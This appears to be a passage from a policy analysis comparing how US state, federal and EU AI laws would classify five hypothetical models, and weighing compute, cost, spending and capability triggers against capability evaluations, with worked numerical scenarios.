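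The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". B is powerful but comparatively cheap, so it fits only half of that description. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, which fall below the threshold, even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. This real example matches B only partly, because weak safeguards are a different problem from dangerous abilities.

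The EU AI Act and the Responsible Advanced AI Act both put B in a strict tier, but for different reasons. B has six times the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, so its provider would have to give notice whether or not the model was dangerous. The provider could contest the presumption, but test results equal to A's would make that very hard. Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, B's compute places it only in the medium tier. It moves up because it has "at least one capability that could pose major security risks", in the definition Mowshowitz quotes.

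### C: a distilled model from a start-up

Of these texts, only RAISE as passed includes a rule for distillation in its definition of a covered model. C cost more than $5 million, so it is a frontier model under this rule if it has "similar or equivalent capabilities" to A, in the wording of AGORA's copy.

The start-up still has no duties, because it has spent less than the $100 million threshold on compute for frontier models. It would have to train 18 models like C to reach that total. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), in which TFAIA refers to SB 53, likewise finds that the distillation clause covers more models while the cost threshold limits which developers are covered.

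C is also so close to the $5 million line that it would no longer count as a frontier model if computing were priced below $1.80 per chip-hour. RAISE lets the developer make a reasonable assessment of the cost, a rule that Mowshowitz calls about as "clear and generous as one could hope". The start-up's choice of market price could therefore decide whether C counts as a frontier model.

New York has since dropped the distillation rule, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

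Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, A's compute probably does not count towards C, because C is a new network rather than a modified version of A. For the same reason, C is probably not a "derivative" under SB 1047. An emergency order against A under the FRONTIER Act would not bind the start-up unless it knowingly acted with A's company.

C is in the EU's lower tier because it generates text and its training used more than 10^23 operations. But the start-up may also have to count the compute used to generate private training text with A. If A uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating slightly more than 3 trillion tokens would add over 6 × 10^24 operations and take C's total past 10^25.

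C could also reach the upper tier because of its abilities, including through the Commission's power to designate smaller models, which CSIS contrasts with the American bills. Someone would first have to find out how capable C is, and of the six laws and bills, only the Responsible Advanced AI Act would routinely require the start-up to test it. C has four times the compute needed for the Act's medium tier, so the start-up would have to register its plan and run the benchmarks every month.

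### D: who is responsible for a fine-tuned copy

SB 1047 is the clearest about D. The model exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* (3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million), so the firm would become its developer and have all of a developer's duties.

Under SB 53, D is a frontier model because its total is 3.4 × 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether the firm is a frontier developer. In Gluck's summary, a frontier developer must intend to use at least 10^26 operations, and the firm itself used only 4 × 10^25. If only those operations count, the firm has no duties. But the law could also be read to mean that anyone who trains D "uses" all the compute counted towards D, including A's. The firm would then be a frontier developer, and its tier would depend on its revenue.

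The narrow reading seems better. Under the broad one, someone who spent $500 fine-tuning A would also be treated as having used 3 × 10^26 operations, and would have to publish the same report as a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. But under the narrow reading, nobody has to report on D.

The FRONTIER Act has the same problem in slightly different words. In the U.S. House text, a frontier developer has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications include the original run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition doesn't clearly require the developer to have supplied all the compute itself, so the broad reading is easier to defend than in California. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office also suggests the broad reading, because it counts the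 original run and calls any entity that trained such a model a frontier developer. Neither document mentions a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model.

RAISE as passed has no rule for fine-tuning. It counts only the cost of the "final training run", which for D is probably the $56 million of fine-tuning. Even if D were a frontier model, the firm would not be a large developer unless it had spent at least another $44 million on frontier models.

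Under the EU's rules, whether the firm counts as a provider depends partly on whether it can find out or estimate A's compute. If it can, the one-third rule for modifications sets the limit at 10^26 operations, and the firm used less than half of that. If it cannot, a much lower limit applies, and the firm used twelve times that amount. Even if the firm knows the figure, a large enough change in D's capabilities or risk could make the firm a provider.

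Inherited compute makes little difference to D's tier under the Responsible Advanced AI Act. D's fine-tuning compute alone is 40 times the medium-tier threshold, and D would probably keep A's dangerous abilities, which would move it to the high tier.

### E: a narrow model

E has a fiftieth of the compute required by the four American laws and bills with a 10^26 threshold. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed exclude it only because of its size. Both refer to an "artificial intelligence model" of any kind, so they would have covered a biology model with A's compute and cost. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would still exclude that larger model, because they require a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output". The EU AI Act excludes E on similar grounds. E has 20 times the compute in the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, but it can only design proteins.

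The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a Senate bill, covered both general-purpose models and models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry" and other sensitive fields. But it set the same threshold of 10^26 operations for both, so E would have been far too small to qualify. Executive Order 14110 reached models like E through a separate biological threshold of 10^23 operations. To cover such models, a law needs both a definition that includes them and a much lower threshold.

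The Responsible Advanced AI Act puts E in the medium tier, at twice the threshold. The Act's short form for specialised systems might make any permit easier to get, though Mowshowitz does not list biology among the examples. Monthly tests would help only if the benchmarks suited a model that cannot answer questions.

A capability-only scheme has the same problem. E would score zero on written questions about laboratory protocols, even if an expert could use it to design a more dangerous toxin. Even on a better test, it would probably stay below this scheme's threshold, because a novice would not know what to do with its output. E might exceed a threshold based on help to experts.

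Capability triggers can also exclude narrow models by definition. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the models in the administration's voluntary framework are best described as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. B would probably qualify under that description and E would not. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* expects small, task-specific models to fall below the framework's classified threshold for cyber capability, though that threshold is irrelevant to a protein model.

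### What a company can know before training

SB 1047 could sort all five models at the start of training, using planned compute and its market price that day. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act can sort A, B, C and E just as early. D's position under these two is unclear, and would still be unclear after the firm finished fine-tuning, because the uncertainty is about what the law means.

Under RAISE as passed, the start-up could not be sure C was a frontier model until it compared the finished model with A, but it would know from its accounts that it had no duties. Under the EU AI Act, A and B can be placed in the upper tier, and E left out, before training. The firm behind D can also work out its position under the one-third indicator if it knows A's compute. For C, the planned compute shows only that the model belongs in at least the lower tier.

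The Responsible Advanced AI Act can place all five models in at least the medium tier based on their training plans. The company training model A could probably predict that its model would be near the frontier and therefore of high concern, but the other companies would need test results or good forecasts to tell whether theirs would be too.

The capability-only scheme cannot sort any of the five models with certainty before training. D is the easiest to predict, because the firm can test A before it starts fine-tuning. B is the hardest, because a forecast based on the usual relationship between compute and capability would put it well below A, and its company might not find out the forecast was wrong until it tested a partly trained model.

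The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends assigning risk tiers repeatedly, at defined points in a system's life. That would catch a model like C whose abilities become clear only in later tests. It would not change B's position under SB 53, because B's operation count would still be 6 × 10^25 at each assessment.

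## Do compute and cost triggers avoid capability evaluations or postpone them?

Compute and cost triggers seem to postpone capability evaluations rather than avoid them. An official applying SB 53 could classify four of the five invented models without testing any of them, but model A's company could hardly meet its duties under the law without tests. How much this matters depends on what the law requires after models are classified and how often the tests are wrong.

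### Four places where a law can use evaluations

- Sorting models: a test result places a model in a tier.
- Choosing the threshold: officials or legislators use test results from existing models to decide where a compute or cost line should be.
- Granting exemptions: a developer above the line uses test results to argue that its model is harmless.
- Setting duties and allowing release: test results determine which safeguards a covered developer needs, or whether it may release the model at all.

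| Scheme | Sorting models | Choosing the threshold | Granting exemptions | Duties and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act | Yes, for the high tier | Yes, in practice, at the yearly review | No, the fast track depends on use | Yes, for permits |
| SB 1047, final text | No | Yes, when the state updates the compute figures | No, though the April text did | Yes, before use or release |
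| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | No | Not required | No | Yes, for large developers |
| RAISE as passed | Only for distilled models | Not required | No | Yes, before deployment |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models below the compute line | Yes, in practice | Yes, to contest the presumption | Yes, in the upper tier |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | Not required | No | Yes, before release |
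| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, in practice, when officials raise it | No | Yes, for large developers and, in practice, emergency orders |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, for cyber abilities | Yes | None | No binding duties |

Every scheme with binding duties uses evaluations in the last column. The EU AI Act uses them in all four places, while SB 53 needs them in only one. Even there, the developer chooses the tests and makes the judgment, so the state can apply most of the law without evaluating a model itself.

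### The postponement argument

The case for saying that these triggers only postpone evaluations has four premises:

1. Compute or cost can sort models without tests of what they can do.
2. Basic duties, such as security and incident reporting, don't need such tests either.
3. Permits, release decisions and emergency orders need a judgment of how dangerous a model is.
4. That judgment rests on evaluations.

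A law with a compute or cost trigger therefore needs evaluations once it imposes more than basic duties, though for fewer models than a law that sorts models by capability.

Some supporters of compute thresholds would accept all of this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends a system that tests every model above a compute threshold and restricts a model only based on its results. If the tests find nothing dangerous at one level of compute, officials raise the threshold. The article's main argument is that without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests that only the largest companies could afford, and most of those tests would be on models that obviously posed no risk.

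Heim and Koessler propose the same order, with compute first and evaluations second. A regulator could require some precautions before the results were in, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. On this view, the compute threshold is meant to postpone evaluations.

### Can compute sort models without tests?

Sara Hooker, who led the AI developer Cohere's research lab, doubts that compute is a useful way to sort models. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

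The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22.5 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter model would use the same amount of compute. In the Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that for any fixed amount of computation at inference, a model with more training compute tends to perform better, though they accept that there are exceptions among specialised models.

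Hooker's objection shows that compute may be a poor way to sort models, but an official can still apply a compute threshold without testing any models, so the first premise holds. She is right about the choice of number, however, because someone has to evaluate models above and below 10^26 operations to find out whether that is a sensible threshold.

Officials also have to keep resetting the compute threshold as developers need less compute for the same abilities. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds each year, one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so a fixed threshold would soon miss models with that ability. Inference can widen the gap, and *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that samples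 many answers or reasons at length. But Heim and Koessler note that lowering the threshold can bring in many start-ups and academics, and that officials may have good reason to raise it if large models prove harmless. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. They suggest that a law state its purpose, for example to cover only the most advanced models, so that officials cannot stretch it too far. They wrongly say that SB 1047's final draft allowed updates only for inflation, when a state agency could have changed the compute figures. Officials need evaluations of models near the threshold to know how far to move it in either direction.

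Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine several measures in a risk index. A threshold at the top 5% would cover ten of 200 models released in a year. If developers also released 200 weak models, it would cover twenty, even though no model had become more dangerous. A developer might not know whether its model was in the top 5% until its competitors had released theirs.

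Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, suggests basing a percentile threshold on regularly updated benchmarks of capability, safety or risk. Someone would then have to test every model before deciding which ones face stricter rules. Heim and Koessler describe a moving threshold that needs no tests because it stays at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This approach requires a reliable compute figure for the largest run, which its developer may not publish.

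### Sorting companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on how much a company spends on AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A spending trigger that covered OpenAI would also have applied to its work on o1-mini.

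They also list questions that a compute rule raises. If a model goes on learning after release, does all the compute it uses to serve customers count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law also cover the next model, which needs less compute because of that discovery? States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one and not in another. A spending rule avoids these questions. A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways of treating related companies as one.

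Three months before this proposal, Arnold and Bernardo compared the two approaches and preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They thought compute offered the best available mix of clarity, ease of verification and connection to risk. That advantage depends partly on how companies make progress. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what each training run would produce because companies relied on ever larger runs. If more progress comes from reinforcement learning and inference, officials will learn less from a compute threshold, and the case for a threshold based on the developer becomes stronger.

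A company trigger still only postpones evaluations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, among other duties, that developers regularly disclose whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and which tests they used. They object, however, to making the law's coverage depend on the results. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

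This is a good argument against a capability-based entry trigger, and a compute trigger also avoids the problem. But the same incentive can return in the upper tier, where a dangerous result brings costly safeguards. Requiring the tests and having outsiders run them would help there, but changing the entry trigger would not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company trigger could miss serious dangers if powerful abilities spread to many smaller developers. They say they don't have a very good answer for how a law should regulate models behind the frontier.

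### Do security and incident reporting need tests?

A developer can protect its model weights, vet its staff and report accidents without knowing exactly what its model can do. Some of the failures that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe are unrelated to a particular model's abilities, so a model evaluation would not reveal them. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check.

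It is hard to decide how much security to require. Defending a model against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than defending it against ordinary criminals, and the extra cost is wasted if the model is harmless. Heim and Koessler would let a developer relax its security if it could show that the model was below a certain level of capability or otherwise safe enough. Evaluations would then return as a way to earn an exemption, and if a test missed a dangerous ability, the developer could relax security on a model that needed it.

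A law can avoid this by setting a fixed minimum for everyone above the line, with no exemptions. The second premise is therefore sound for minimum duties but not for duties that vary with the danger. Incident reporting is limited in a different way, because the government usually learns about a problem only after something has gone wrong.

### Do release decisions need tests?

Officials can block a release without publishing any test or standard. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, says that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. But an official who blocks one model for safety reasons and allows another has still judged that the first is more dangerous. Keeping the criteria secret makes that judgment harder to check. The third premise fails only if the law treats every model above the threshold alike, for example by banning them all.

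The fourth premise is a little too strong. If a model has already helped someone carry out a serious attack, that is enough evidence of the capability without a benchmark. Reports from staff or evidence from a company's internal use might also justify an emergency order. A new model has much less of a record, so a decision about its release has to rely mainly on tests of that model or similar ones.

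Arnold and Bernardo suggest an exemption that needs no capability test. Some requirements could stop applying to a model once it had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. This could work for common harms, but it would provide little reassurance about rare ones. A model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 97% chance of causing none in its first six months.

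Evidence of danger can therefore come from sources other than evaluations, but before release there is often little else. Evaluations are weakest when a developer uses them to show that a model is safe. Heim and Koessler observe that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, so tests may miss many dangerous models.

### Designs that try to do without evaluations

A law could require every model above the compute line to have the same safeguards, such as strong weight security and filters that block requests for help with weapons. Nobody would have to test a model to know which rules applied. Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute to decide on safeguards, but accept that it can make sense when the line is so high that it affects only a few wealthy companies. A line at 10^26 would probably meet that condition for now.

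Choosing the safeguards is harder. A list written for today's models may do nothing about an ability that first appears next year, and officials would learn about it mainly from evaluations. Someone also has to test whether the filters work. This would test the safeguard, not the model's full ability, but it has similar problems, because testers may not think of the method an attacker will use.

Another approach is to audit the company's conduct. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that cover information security, the internal use of models and how a company makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a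 near-term goal for the most advanced. It says the top two are not yet feasible.

These audits would supplement evaluations. Brundage and colleagues argue that isolated tests of models are not enough, but they still want auditors to evaluate a company's systems. An auditor who looked only at a company's conduct could confirm that it had run every test it promised, even if all of them had missed a dangerous ability.

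Auditors could go further and judge whether the company's practices were adequate. ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or current proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. But an auditor can't judge whether safeguards are adequate without some estimate of what the model can do.

The executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers, which would face the same difficulty. According to an article in Lawfare, its rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Although the industry would write the rules, it would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer and a way to judge which models are dangerous.

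Liability avoids thresholds altogether. Companies can release what they like but have to pay for the harm they cause. This works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose a start-up worth $200 million releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the start-up can lose at most $200 million, so its expected loss is only $2 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would want to know how dangerous the model was before setting a price.

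Courts would probably look at evaluations too, at least when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) suggests that courts could also treat compute as an indicator of a system's risk. Heim and Koessler say liability should not depend on a compute threshold. The two positions are compatible if a court treats high compute as one piece of evidence and can still hold the developer of a small model responsible.

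A compute ceiling comes closest to avoiding evaluations. It bans anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute, so nobody has to decide whether a particular large model is safe enough to release. However, the ban also stops harmless and very useful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a compute ceiling in a draft treaty.

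*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, explains that such a limit works only if training advanced models requires large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and if models below the limit are not dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, because a developer could spread one large run across many small clusters. Governments might respond by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers.

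The second condition makes evaluations necessary again. Governments would have to keep testing models below the ceiling to find out whether better methods had made them dangerous, and lower the ceiling if they had. But they would use those tests to set one ceiling for everyone, so they would not need to judge every model before its release. They could rely on tests even less by setting the ceiling very low, though they would then ban more models that are harmless.

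### Ten dangerous models, eight of them above the line

Most designs rely on evaluations somewhere, so it matters what happens to a dangerous model that the tests miss. Suppose developers train ten dangerous models in a year. Eight are above the compute threshold, and capability tests miss 30% of dangerous models regardless of size.

Under a capability-only law, all ten models are tested. On average, seven are placed in the upper tier and three are missed, leaving those three with no duties. Under a compute-first law, the eight models above the compute line have basic duties and are then tested. On average, the tests identify 5.6 of the eight for the upper tier, and the 2.4 they miss keep their basic duties. The two models below the line have no duties.

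The compute-first law therefore leaves fewer dangerous models with no duties, but it also puts fewer of them in the upper tier. The table gives averages for different values of both assumptions.

| Dangerous models above the line | Share missed by tests | Compute first: no duties | Compute first: basic duties only | Compute first: upper tier | Capability only: no duties | Capability only: upper tier |
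|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 30% | 2 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 of 10 | 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 of 10 | 10% | 2 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 10 | 30% | 4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3 | 7 |

The compute-first law leaves fewer dangerous models without duties whenever tests miss a larger share of them than the share below the compute line. With eight dangerous models above the line, the two laws do equally well if tests miss 20%, and the capability-only law does better if they miss less. The capability-only law also does better if improved algorithms move two more dangerous models below the line, as in the last row. Under a cost trigger, cheaper computing could have the same effect.

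If its tests are equally good, the capability-only law always puts at least as many dangerous models in the upper tier as the compute-first law. They may not be, because it has to test far more models. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, warns that a compute line can overwhelm evaluators with large but harmless models. Testing every model would usually make this worse. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 40 are above the line. The compute-first law requires 40 evaluations, which identify 5.6 dangerous models, or about one for every seven evaluations. Evaluating the other 960 models would identify only 1.4 more, or about one for every 690 evaluations.

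If evaluators had to rush the extra work, their tests would probably get worse. In the original example, if the capability-only law's tests missed more than 44% of the dangerous models they examined and the compute-first law's tests still missed 30%, the compute-first law would put a larger number of dangerous models in the upper tier.

The comparison also depends on how much harm the basic duties prevent. Under the original assumptions, the capability-only law puts 1.4 more models in the upper tier, while the compute-first law applies basic duties to 2.4 models that its tests miss. If all ten models are equally dangerous, the compute-first law prevents more harm only if the basic duties are more than about 58% as effective as the upper tier's duties (1.4 ÷ 2.4). That seems unlikely if the basic duties are a short public report and incident reporting, as for SB 53's smaller developers. It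 is more plausible if they include strong security and outside monitoring.

A law could also combine the two approaches by giving basic duties to every model above the line and testing models on both sides of it. In the original example, the tests would find seven of the ten dangerous models. Of the other three, 2.4 would have basic duties and 0.6 would have none. The EU AI Act could work roughly like this if the Commission actively looked for capable models below 10^25. It would not have to fully evaluate all 960 small models, because a screen that takes less work, like METR's, could pick out the ones worth testing, though it would miss some dangerous models.
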